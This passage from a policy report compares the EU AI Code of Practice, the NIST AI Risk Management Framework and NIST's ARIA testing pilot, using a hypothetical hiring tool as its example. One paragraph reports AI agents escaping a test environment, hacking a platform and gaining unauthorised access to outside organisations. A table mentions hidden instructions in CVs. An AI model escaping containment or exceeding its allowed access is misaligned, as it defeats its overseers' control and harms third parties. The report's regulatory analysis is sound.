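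To decide whether to release a model, the developer defines measurable risk tiers in advance, based mainly on capabilities, and explains why a model in a given tier would be acceptable. It must leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that users might defeat. If the risk is unacceptable, it must not release the model until it has reduced the risk and repeated the assessment cycle.

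To mitigate the hacking model's risks, the developer could train it to refuse certain requests, filter its answers, or at first give access only to vetted security firms. The developer must also protect the model's parameters from theft, including by a team of about ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend.

A developer must give the AI Office access to a Model Report by the day it releases a model. The report must justify the decision to release the model and include the evaluation results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. A developer acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim one. Developers must update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

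After release, the developer monitors the model by collecting user feedback, watching public forums for signs of misuse, and giving outside researchers free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. If the model contributes to a serious incident, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm.

| Harm to which the model contributed | Deadline after the developer learns of its involvement |
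|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The remaining commitments concern responsibilities within the company, record-keeping and the publication of summaries.

This is in some ways stricter than the procedure for hiring tools. The developer must send its report to the AI Office without being asked and must normally involve outside testers, whereas a hiring-tool vendor shows its file only to an authority that asks. But the AI Office does not approve the model before release, and the developer sets its own risk tiers, much as the vendor chooses its own bias threshold. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that signatories may select any measures they consider "appropriate" or "state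 of the art" if they justify the choice. They think this flexibility may help the Code keep up with the technology, but that it also invites different interpretations and complicates enforcement.

### What evaluators must assume about the finished product

The chapter applies only to models, but its drafters wanted developers to test more than the bare model. Under its recitals, signatories should take account of the system architecture, the other software around the model and the computing power available when it runs, as far as they can reasonably foresee these. Appendix 3.2 requires evaluators to match the expected use of the model, for example with equivalent tools and scaffolding (the code around a model that lets it work through a task in many steps). They must also consider products that the developer plans or is considering, and products that already use similar models if the developer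 knows about these and cannot rule out a similar use of its own model.

If customers already connect the previous model to code editors and web browsers, the developer cannot test the new one for hacking ability in a plain chat window. The developer must explain in the Model Report what it assumed about how others will build the model into systems, and revise the report if these uses change materially. The weakness is that the developer may not learn of a new use for some time, for example if a start-up invents a new kind of product a month after release.

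These rules would do little for the hiring tool. The Code lists discriminatory bias as a possible source of systemic risk, and the developer surely knows that some customers screen CVs. But a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and Karvonen and Marks found racial gaps in much smaller ones. The developer could reasonably conclude that hiring bias is not a systemic risk, which would leave the testing to the vendor.

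### What the Code says about interaction

The Code deals with interaction between AI systems more directly than the high-risk rules do. Appendix 1.3 lists sources of systemic risk that signatories must take into account. They include model propensities (what a model tends to do), such as "colluding" with other models or systems and "mis-coordination or conflict" with them. They also include access to tools, "including other AI models/systems", and interactions with other AI. The examples of safety measures in Measure 5.1 include "techniques to enable safe ecosystems of AI agents", such as ways to identify models, special communication protocols and tools for monitoring incidents.

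The appendix lists collusion and miscoordination as *potential* sources of risk, to consider when identifying risks. A developer that decides that collusion plays no part in any of its systemic risks would not have to test for it. The ecosystem techniques are one item in a list of examples, and Gardhouse and colleagues are right that the Code does not oblige anyone to adopt them. Nugteren, in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a brief for the Quebec AI institute Mila, reads more into the Code than it contains when he describes these propensities as "requiring evaluation" and the ecosystem techniques as a requirement.

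Nugteren's main objection would stand even if every developer ran these tests. She argues that a propensity test, which measures the tendencies of one model, cannot detect dynamics that exist only when models interact. As evidence, she cites *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, a 2024 study by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt. In one experiment, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with less than 3% when either worked alone. This shows that results for separate models do not necessarily carry over to a combination. It is weaker evidence about models that interact by chance, because the study concerns people who combine models on purpose.

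A defender of the Code can reply that propensities are still evidence about what happens when models interact. A driver's reaction time, combined with information about the traffic, helps predict a pile-up, even though it does not determine whether one will happen. Xu's hiring study worked similarly. A model's preference for CVs it wrote shows up in tests of that model alone, and Xu then used simulations to estimate the effect on applicants.

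The Code also allows tests involving more than one model. Measure 3.2 requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and "emergent properties", and gives simulations as an example of a method. A developer could have its model negotiate with copies of itself, or with a competitor's model that it uses as a paying customer. Such a test could show before release whether the model raises prices whenever its counterpart does, although actual prices would also depend on other sellers.

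This reply has limits. Xu knew which tendency to look for, and the size of the estimated effect depended on what the simulations assumed about the market. Some group effects need no special tendency. When employers share a model, it can reject the same applicants repeatedly just by scoring them consistently, which an evaluator would normally count as a strength. The number of combinations is also a problem, since twenty models can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, before counting different versions, instructions and tools. Nugteren accepts that providers cannot test against every possible partner. The tests that the Code encourages can therefore reveal that a model is likely to behave badly alongside other systems, but a good result is much weaker evidence about any particular group of systems.

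### Signatories, powers and staff

The European Commission's web page on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice listed 28 signatories in spring 2026, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the large Chinese developers, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, are not on the list. The Act still binds companies that have not signed, but they must demonstrate compliance another way.

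The Code gives its signatories less legal protection than a harmonised standard would. Under Articles 53 and 55, complying with a harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity, and providers can rely on the Code until such standards exist. Gardhouse and colleagues write that following the Code creates this presumption, but according to the chapter itself, adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". The standards could take a long time, because as of October 2026 the Commission had not made the standardisation request for general-purpose models that starts the process.

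For the first year, the AI Office could not penalise anyone for breaking these rules. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

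The AI Office used these powers within weeks. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), an article on the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, reports more than thirty recipients. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and downstream providers, so the hiring vendor can now report a developer that withholds information.

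Two incidents in the summer of 2026 presented a harder case. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, describes an OpenAI agent that escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A recent Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests for information about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman had said in September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". No fines or recalls have been reported so far.

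*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that the OpenAI agent escaped during testing, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before release. The argument for exclusion would be weaker for any model that was already on the market. The Code also covers development before release, and both companies have signed it, but a voluntary code cannot extend the law's scope.

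Enforcement also depends on whether the AI Office has enough people to check what developers send it. Gardhouse and colleagues report that it had 125 staff in late 2025, close to its goal of 140, but spread over six units, some of which promote AI rather than police it. The experts who led the drafting of the Code wanted 100 people in the AI safety unit alone. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the unit with the new powers has 36 people. If this is the safety unit, as seems likely, it has just over a third of the staff that the drafters wanted. METR, a research organisation that mostly tests leading models for risks from autonomous action, has about 30 people for that task alone.

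The AI Office's lower pay makes it difficult to close the gap. Gardhouse and colleagues estimate base salaries for senior technical staff at $52,000 to $109,000 in the AI Office, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute and $200,000 to $340,000 for technical roles at METR. They also found no clear plan for how the AI Office would obtain the computing power to test the largest models. It could hire outside evaluators for some of this work, and it has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. The Model Reports give the AI Office substantial evidence to start from, but it needs staff and computers to rerun the tests if it is to check a developer's results independently.

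## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

Any organisation that designs, buys or uses AI may follow the AI RMF, whereas the EU Act applies to companies because of the AI they sell or how they use it. In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to write the framework. The agency held three workshops and took comments on a concept paper and two drafts before publishing the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023).

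Older guidance on software risk did not fit AI well. An AI system may behave differently when the data it receives changes, developers find it hard to predict how a large pre-trained model will fail, and standards for testing such systems are immature. NIST also judged that existing frameworks could not adequately manage harmful bias or the risks of AI obtained from another company, and the hiring tool has both problems.

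The framework defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. It sets no acceptable level of risk, so each organisation decides how much it will accept within legal limits. An employer therefore must choose its own limit for a racial gap in the ranking, much as the vendor does under the EU Act.

### Seven characteristics of trustworthy AI

NIST describes trustworthy AI by seven characteristics. The last column of the table applies each of them to the hiring tool.

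| Characteristic | Meaning | Example for the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | The system does what its intended use requires, and keeps doing it | People who can do the job rank near the top |
| Safe | It does not endanger life, health, property or the environment | Of little concern for most vacancies |
| Secure and resilient | It withstands attacks and unexpected events, or recovers from them | Hidden instructions in a CV do not raise the score |
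| Accountable and transparent | People can get information about the system, and someone answers for its results | Applicants can find out that a tool ranked them, and who is responsible |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how the system produced an output and what the output means | The sentence about each applicant reflects what affected the score |
| Privacy-enhanced | It protects people's control over their information | The vendor does not reuse CVs for other purposes |
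| Fair, with harmful bias managed | The organisation looks for harmful bias and discrimination and deals with them | A different name does not change the ranking |

Validity and reliability are the basis for the other characteristics, since a tool that ranks applicants badly is of no use, however private or well explained it is. The characteristics can also conflict. An employer that collects no data on ethnicity protects its applicants' privacy but cannot compare results between ethnic groups. NIST expects organisations to settle such conflicts openly and justify their choices, but it offers no formula for doing so.

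NIST looks beyond the model for sources of bias, which can include unrepresentative data, the practices of an organisation or a society, and the way people interpret a system's output. A recruiter who trusts a system's ranking of candidates too much is an example of the last kind. NIST adds that a system with balanced predictions may still be unfair, for instance if people with disabilities cannot use it.

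### The four functions, applied to the hiring tool

The core of the framework is 72 short statements, called subcategories, grouped under four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Each describes a result, such as having "Test sets, metrics, and details about the tools used" on record, without prescribing a method. A separate online Playbook lists suggested actions. Organisations may choose which subcategories to use and work through the functions in any order, although NIST expects most organisations to start with Govern and then Map.

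Suppose an American retail chain subscribes to the hiring tool to hire shift supervisors. The chain enters a description of the company and sets the tool to recommend only the top 10% of applicants.

Govern covers the organisation as a whole. The retailer adds the tool to its inventory of AI systems (GOVERN 1.6), records which laws apply (GOVERN 1.1), and decides who is responsible for what (GOVERN 2.1). Its executives take responsibility for decisions about the risks (GOVERN 2.3). Because the tool comes from another company, the retailer also needs a policy on third-party risks (GOVERN 6.1) and, if it considers the tool high-risk, a plan for when the tool fails (GOVERN 6.2). The plan could simply be for recruiters to read applications themselves for a week.

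Under Map, the retailer describes the situation in which it will use the tool. MAP 1.1 covers the intended purpose, the setting, the users and their expectations, the relevant laws, and the assumptions behind them. An honest description would mention that store managers do the recruiting between other tasks and seldom look past the first page. The vendor has to guess at such facts when it tests its product for several hundred customers, but the retailer can ask its own staff.

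The retailer must also map the risks of the tool's components, including those from third parties (MAP 4.1), and identify the controls on them (MAP 4.2). It would need to ask the vendor which language model the tool uses and whether that model reasons before it answers, because Karvonen and Marks found that this setting could remove the racial gap. MAP 5.1 then calls for the retailer to estimate how likely and how large each effect is, based on sources such as earlier uses and public incident reports. The retailer uses this information to make a first decision on whether to go ahead.

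The retailer tests the tool under the Measure function. MEASURE 2.3 has an organisation demonstrate performance "for conditions similar to deployment setting(s)", so the retailer would test the tool with its own company description and vacancies and the 10% limit. A test with an empty description box and a lenient setting would not meet this standard. MEASURE 2.11 covers fairness and bias.

The retailer does not have to wait for years of applications to run this test. It can take CVs it already holds, put two different names on each, and compare the recommendations. Suppose that for 8% of CVs the tool recommends only the version with the first name, and for 2% only the version with the second, a net gap of 6 percentage points. With *p* and *q* for these two shares, the number of CVs needed at the usual error rates is approximately:

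n ≈ (1.96 × √(p + q) + 0.84 × √(p + q − (p − q)²))² ÷ (p − q)²

The paired test needs about 220 CVs, each scored twice, instead of roughly 1,100 real applicants per group, because it compares each CV with itself. The retailer also does not have to know any applicant's ethnicity. However, the test detects only reactions to names, not to other clues such as an alumni network, and it cannot show what store managers do with the list.

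Under MEASURE 1.1, organisations should also document any risks they cannot measure. MEASURE 1.3 calls for regular assessments that involve independent assessors or internal experts who did not build the system. After launch, the retailer monitors how the tool and its components behave (MEASURE 2.4). The vendor may replace the underlying model at any time, so the retailer would be wise to keep the 220 CVs and repeat the test after every update. Applicants should have a way to report problems and appeal results (MEASURE 3.3).

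Under Manage, the retailer decides what to do about its findings. It determines whether the tool achieves its purpose and whether to proceed (MANAGE 1.1). Its options for a serious risk include reducing it, avoiding it, transferring it to someone else or accepting it (MANAGE 1.3). If the test showed a gap of 6 points, the retailer might loosen the 10% limit and test again, or ask the vendor to let the model reason first. It should also weigh alternatives that do not use AI (MANAGE 2.1), record the risks that remain (MANAGE 1.4) and be able to switch the tool off (MANAGE 2.4).

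MANAGE 3.1 and 3.2 cover regular monitoring of third-party resources and pre-trained models. The retailer can do only part of this monitoring, because it sees the tool's output but the vendor chooses the model and the model's developer decides when to change it. The retailer depends on both companies to tell it about changes.

### What the employer holds at the end

A retailer that did all of this would have a substantial file.

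| Function | Records | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Inventory entry, policies, names of those responsible, backup plan | An executive takes responsibility for the tool |
| Map | Description of the vacancies, users and settings; list of outside components | The tool is worth testing |
| Measure | Test methods and results, and a list of risks nobody could measure | The 10% limit produces too large a gap |
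| Manage | Changes, remaining risks, procedures for monitoring and appeals | Use the tool with a looser limit, and stop if the gap returns |

The file contains no certificate, and the retailer does not send it to NIST. An organisation that wants a certificate can seek one under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. Accredited bodies issue these certificates, typically for three years with annual audits, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026), which compares the standard with the AI RMF and the EU Act. The certificates cover how an organisation manages AI, not the tool itself.

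The AI RMF gives the user much of the work that the EU rules give the seller. The retailer's file would contain an assessment of its own use of the system, which most private employers in the EU do not have to make. But the retailer could skip the bias test and still say it uses the framework.

NIST suggests "profiles" for adapting the framework to a particular use, and gives hiring as an example. An organisation can also write one profile of its current practice and another of the practice it wants, then plan how to close the gaps. This would help a small employer that cannot do everything at once.

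### Is the AI RMF about single systems?

Much of the text supports the critics. NIST writes of assessing "each AI system an organization develops or deploys", and an organisation can inventory only its own systems. None of the 72 subcategories mentions interaction between AI systems that separate companies control. The subcategories on third parties cover suppliers, such as the vendor and the model's developer, but not the rival tool that another employer uses or the chatbot that an applicant uses at home.

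NIST's advice on priorities could even lead organisations to pay less attention to such interactions. It says that systems that interact only with other computer systems and are trained on data that is not sensitive "may call for lower initial prioritization". A program that sets prices by reading competitors' prices could fit this description. NIST adds that organisations should keep reviewing these systems because they can have downstream effects on safety or society.

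The introduction and appendices take a broader view. NIST calls AI systems "socio-technical", meaning that people and institutions influence what they do. Its list of sources of risk includes who operates a system, the social context, and "its interactions with other AI systems". NIST warns that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in real use, and that AI risks can span several organisations. Its examples of possible harm include harm to the global financial system and supply chains.

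MAP 1.1 and MEASURE 2.3 deal almost entirely with the setting in which a system is used, so the criticism that the framework ignores this setting is hard to sustain. The framework also covers outside components, although an organisation may struggle to get the necessary information from its suppliers. The criticism about interaction between systems is much stronger, because NIST recognised the risk in its introduction but gave no one the task of addressing it.

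Even so, an organisation could examine some interactions under the existing text. Applicants' use of chatbots is one of the conditions in which the retailer uses the tool, so a thorough test under MEASURE 2.3 would include CVs polished with different chatbots. This could reveal the advantage that Xu found for applicants whose chatbot matched the screening software. The retailer has no comparable test for repeated rejections by employers that share a model.

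NIST went somewhat further in the Generative AI Profile, a companion document published in July 2024 on systems that produce text, images and other content. Dhiman counts twelve areas of risk and more than 200 suggested actions in it, each tied to one of the four functions. One area is the value chain. Organisations build products from other companies' models, data and software, often without knowing where these came from or how well the supplier vetted them. For the hiring tool, the chain runs from the retailer to the vendor, then to the model's developer and the sources of its training data. A fault in that data could affect the ranking without the retailer learning the cause.

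The profile also describes risks that go beyond any one system or organisation, such as algorithmic monoculture, in which many organisations rely on one model. But the actions it suggests are still ones that a single organisation can take. Value-chain checks help the retailer deal with its suppliers, but they don't connect it with the other employers that use the same model.

### How voluntary guidance gains legal force

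Contracts are the simplest way to make the framework binding. If the retailer's contract requires the vendor to supply bias results under MEASURE 2.11 and announce every model change, a vendor that fails to do either is in breach. Large buyers can impose such terms on many suppliers. Dhiman reports that US agencies and procurement processes increasingly treat the AI RMF as an expected baseline, so a company that wants to sell to them may in practice have to follow it.

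States can also reward companies for following the NIST framework. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans a short list of practices, including using AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review can avoid liability if it substantially complies with NIST's latest Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework for AI risk.

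This would not help the retailer much. A racial gap in its rankings would most likely be unintentional, and under the Texas law an unequal result is not enough to prove intent. The retailer's greater worry would be federal employment law, which contains no defence for users of the AI RMF. The retailer's file might still help if it showed, for example, a search for less discriminatory alternatives, but it could hurt if it showed that the retailer had found a gap and accepted it.

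Under Colorado's 2024 AI law, a company could escape liability by proving certain facts, including that it followed the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001 (an affirmative defence). Dhiman reports that the state repealed and replaced this law in 2026, so older compliance guides that present the defence as current are out of date. Any protection for companies now depends on the replacement statute.

The framework is not well suited to the role these laws give it. NIST wrote it for organisations to adapt and set no pass mark or minimum set of subcategories. A court deciding whether a company "substantially" complied would have to work out which of the 72 subcategories mattered for that company and how thoroughly it should have followed them.

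### Revision and a change of terms

Federal support for the framework has changed with the administration. In January 2025, President Trump rescinded the 2023 executive order that had promoted the framework, but the framework stayed in place because it did not depend on the order. In July 2025, the White House used its AI Action Plan to call on NIST to revise the framework and remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

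The most obvious candidates for removal are GOVERN 3, which covers workforce diversity, and the mention of demographic diversity in MAP 1.2. Removing them would not affect the subcategories on the setting of use or third-party components, and the Action Plan's instruction does not address interaction between systems. In mid-2026, Dhiman described the revision as under way, but NIST does not appear to have published a revised text yet, so version 1.0 remains current. The agency had already planned a formal review by 2028. A new version of the Generative AI Profile would have an immediate effect in Texas, where the law refers to the most recent version.

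NIST is also planning a profile for critical infrastructure, such as power and water supply. Its *Super intelligence* page, last changed on 30 September 2026, lists a concept note for the profile. Infrastructure operators depend on one another, so this profile would be a natural place for advice on failures that spread between organisations.

That page's title comes from a White House executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Since 29 September, federal agencies have been supposed to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order renames the technology without changing it, although "superintelligence" ordinarily means an intellect beyond that of any human. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, notes that existing legal definitions stay the same for now. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc,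 2026) reports that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new definition.

Agencies have not used the new term consistently. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some still wrote "AI" in December. NIST's page has the new title but still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its old name. Anyone searching for NIST's recent work needs to try both terms.

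### Criticism of the text

NIST wrote the framework before companies used AI agents widely. Dhiman sees a widening gap between agents and all three instruments he compares, and notes that people outside NIST have proposed an agent profile to fill it. The existing subcategories cover listing an agent in an inventory, testing it and switching it off, but they offer no specific advice on what permissions it should have, how it should identify itself to other agents, or when it should ask a person before acting.

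In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) scored 16 frameworks against 193 security threats to multi-agent systems. They counted a threat as covered if a framework gave at least moderate guidance on it.

| Framework | Share of the 193 threats covered |
|---|---|
| Agentic Security Initiative of OWASP, a software security organisation (highest) | 65.3% |
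| AI RMF | 48.7% |
| Responsible AI guidelines of the US Defense Innovation Unit (lowest) | 6.2% |

The AI RMF ranked sixth, covering about 94 of the threats. This is a respectable result for a general document from 2023, since the top framework was written specifically for agents and covers only about 32 more. "NIST GenAI", presumably the Generative AI Profile, fell in the lower group.

The scores should not carry too much weight. Moderate guidance includes indirect coverage, so a general recommendation to monitor a system could count towards several threats. Nguyen and colleagues also used generative AI to draw up the threats, and one expert checked the first round. Because the study concerns security, it does not measure how well a framework deals with harm that arises without an attack, such as when two pricing programs push each other's prices up.

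NIST has begun to respond on security. In November 2026 it released a draft report that classifies attacks on AI agents and describes ways to limit them (NIST, 2026). Comments are open until 18 December. Its separate work on standards for agents is at an early stage. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes a meeting in May with more than 400 participants. After the meeting, the agency listed sharing information about incidents and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as areas for future work. Shared incident reports would be useful to the retailer, which otherwise learns only about its own problems.

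The fullest criticism of the framework's approach came from the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights organisation, which commented on the second draft in September 2022. It objected, among other things, that companies will not give up a profitable product because of voluntary advice, and that without a regulator or a binding agreement behind the framework, incentives would continue to favour profit. NIST concedes much of this in the final text, where it writes that use of the framework alone will not "provide the appropriate incentives". The framework's defenders can fairly reply that NIST is not a regulator and that legislators can supply the incentives, as Texas has tried to do on a small scale.

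The ACLU (2022) also wanted the people affected by AI to help make decisions about it, and objected that the draft gave them only a "consultative" role. Version 1.0 no longer uses that wording, but the substance has changed less. Under MEASURE 1.3, organisations consult affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so the retailer decides whether its applicants have any say. The right to appeal in MEASURE 3.3 is more concrete, but applicants have it only if the retailer adopts that measure.

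The ACLU also objected that the draft treated abandoning a system as a drastic step. It argued that this should be routine, and cited Amazon, which scrapped a hiring program that was inefficient and biased against women. Version 1.0 gives organisations several points at which they can stop, and MANAGE 2.1 has them consider alternatives without AI. The retailer would compare the cost of testing and monitoring the tool with the cost of having people read the applications.

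The ACLU had also warned that a tool may seem low-risk while few organisations use it but become riskier as its market share grows. Version 1.0 does not address this directly. An employer assesses the risk of its own use, and that risk stays the same whether ten or ten thousand others have bought the product.

The ACLU pointed out that testing a system in conditions like those of deployment, as MEASURE 2.3 requires, does not establish that those conditions will stay the same. Its comment addressed a draft, but the key phrase remains in the final version. A model trained on data about commuting or shopping before the COVID-19 pandemic could have passed such a test in 2019 and failed badly a year later, perhaps without any sign that something was wrong. Organisations would therefore need to measure the setting as well as the system. The retailer, for example, could check each quarter whether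 the mix of vacancies has changed or whether more applicants now use chatbots.

Version 1.0 partly addresses this. MEASURE 3.1 covers tracking unexpected and emergent risks in actual use, and MEASURE 4.3 covers using field data to identify improvements or declines in performance. Neither explicitly recommends monitoring the surroundings for change.

People are part of these surroundings, and they can make a system's results better or worse. The ACLU cites research on a tool that helps staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which child welfare reports to investigate. The staff sometimes reduced the racial disparities that strictly following the tool would have produced. In the hiring experiment, by contrast, people mostly adopted a biased AI's choices. A test of the software alone could not have predicted either result. NIST has since run a pilot, ARIA, that tests AI systems with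 people using them.

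## Testing in the setting of use: NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST set up ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) to find out how to test a system under conditions like those of its deployment, as the AI RMF recommends. In the pilot, NIST tested applications with scripted prompts, with people who tried to break them, and with people who simply used them. The results are therefore directly relevant to the criticism that assessments miss the deployment context.

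### Where the criticism comes from

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the argument most bluntly in *AI safety is not a model property* (AI Snake Oil, 2024). Their main example is a phishing email, which may contain only a note that a project deadline is close and a request to open an attachment. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model that wrote the email has no access to. A developer could stop this misuse inside the model only by making it refuse to write emails at all, which would also block ordinary marketing. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, for example in email scanners.

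Narayanan and Kapoor also see a problem with incentives. A developer that catches its model giving out dangerous information can retrain it and avoid bad press. But it has no such fix for criminals misusing the model through harmless-looking requests, so it may prefer not to look for that misuse. They therefore want outsiders to lead red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail.

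Despite its broad title, the essay is mainly about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor think its argument applies less strongly to bias and accidents. They accept that models should refuse to produce some content, such as sexual images of children, in any context. Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. His position is fairly close to what Narayanan and Kapoor concede.

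A few months before their essay, *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) had turned the same idea into a plan for testing. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, borrowed from safety engineering. Engineers in some hazardous industries used to assess a whole system by examining each component for possible failures and adding up the results. This works badly when people and software interact freely, because the harm may come from their interaction. Weidinger and colleagues proposed three layers of evaluation, each adding context. They illustrate the layers with misinformation, but the layers also fit the hiring tool.

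| Layer | Misinformation | Hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Does the system produce false statements? | Does a different name change an applicant's score? |
| Human interaction | Do the people who use it believe them? | Do recruiters follow a skewed ranking? |
| Systemic impact | Do people lose trust in shared media? | Do many employers reject the same applicants? |

Weidinger and colleagues call capability tests "critical, but insufficient". In October 2023, they surveyed the existing safety evaluations of generative AI and found that most were capability tests and very few covered the other two layers. Singapore AISI wrote in July 2026 that a large share of evaluation research still focuses on models.

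Engineers in older fields routinely assess safety for a specific context. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this "downstream" safety and gives the example of a self-driving car, which engineers assess for particular road layouts, speed limits and weather. Safety work on large language models is mostly "upstream", because it examines whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb, whatever the application. A carmaker can restrict its car to motorways in daylight, but the developer of a general-purpose model has no comparably short list of settings to test.

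### How NIST ran the pilot

NIST drew on the work of Weidinger and colleagues when it planned ARIA in 2024. Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, according to its report, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025). Each was a chatbot that took on one or more of three tasks: discussing a television series without spoilers, planning a meal around someone's dietary needs, and planning a trip.

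NIST chose harmless tasks that resemble more serious ones. A chatbot that gives away the end of a television series fails to protect information, as does one that leaks personal data. A recipe that ignores an allergy stands in for failures of personalisation, including harmful bias, and an invented landmark stands in for any falsehood that a model states with confidence. NIST set rules, or guardrails, for each task. An application could break them by releasing prohibited information or by withholding permitted information, so a television chatbot that refused to discuss the plot at all would also fail.

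*Model testing* used fixed scripts, typically run by a single engineer. NIST (2025) published only 16 prompts with the report: three about the series *Friends*, eight about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, and five about a weekend trip to Baltimore.

In *red teaming*, 51 people tried to break the guardrails, for instance by getting the travel planner to suggest a drive from San Diego to Honolulu. NIST points out that red teaming can uncover harmful behaviour but cannot show whether people encounter it in regular use.

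*Field testing* covered regular use. Nineteen people chatted with the applications until they had the information they wanted, choosing their own series, meals and trips. They then filled in a questionnaire on whether the answers were helpful, accurate and complete, whether they trusted the application, and how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip.

Seven annotators then judged the conversations. The pilot report lists 508 annotated dialogues and 1,582 annotations. The numbers of testers come from *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper by members of the same team. It reports only 196 annotated sessions, possibly because it analyses just three pairings of an application with a task.

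### How answers become a score

NIST combined the judgements of annotators and testers into the Contextual Robustness Index, a score from 0 to 10 on which a higher number means more risk. The pilot scored only validity and reliability, which together form one of the AI RMF's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI.

The calculation starts with single answers. For questions that testers answered on a scale from 1 (bad) to 7 (good), most of the published values fit a simple conversion:

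risk = 10 × (7 − rating) ÷ 6

A rating of 6 for helpfulness becomes a risk of 1.67, and a rating of 4, the middle of the scale, becomes 5.00. NIST then averaged the answers to each question, and averaged the questions to get one score for the annotators and one for the testers. For the field testers' answers, it used the median instead of the mean. It averaged the annotators' and testers' scores to get a score for each level of testing, and took the highest of the three levels as the application's overall score.

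For example, the annotators' scores for the meal planner on five questions in model testing averaged 6.30 (9.00, 7.00, 5.33, 4.24 and 5.95). Scripted tests have no users to survey, so 6.30 was also the score for the model testing level. It became the overall score because it was higher than the results from red teaming and field testing.

Using the highest level is cautious because good results with users cannot hide a bad result elsewhere. However, it also means that the level with the least data can determine the outcome. Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the meal planner's worst scores came from small samples and carried through to the top-level score.

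### Where the levels disagreed

The three examples NIST published involve different applications and tasks, so readers can meaningfully compare the numbers within a column but not across columns.

| | Travel planner | Television chatbot | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall (highest) | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

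The travel planner and the television chatbot each did best in the scripted test, as critics of model testing would predict. The travel planner's risk score was more than three times as high with ordinary users as in the scripted test. But the meal planner did far worse in the scripted test than with people, so a scripted test can also make an application look riskier than its users find it.

Some of the differences arise because NIST did not use the same questions at every level. For instance, annotators checked answers for superfluous information only in red teaming and field testing, and all three applications did badly on this. A fairer comparison uses only the five questions that annotators answered at every level. The averages for model testing, red teaming and field testing are then 0.72, 3.04 and 2.13 for the travel planner, 2.29, 3.74 and 2.88 for the television chatbot, and 6.30,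 3.41 and 2.84 for the meal planner. The direction of the gaps stays the same, but the television chatbot's gap between model testing and field testing shrinks from 2.0 points to 0.6, and its worst level is now red teaming.

The television chatbot's overall score also depends on using the median. Its field testers gave middling ratings on three questions (5.00 each) and better ones on the other two (1.67 and 0.0). The median is 5.00 and the mean is 3.33. If the mean were used instead, field testing would no longer be the riskiest level, and the overall score would fall from 4.29 to 3.55.

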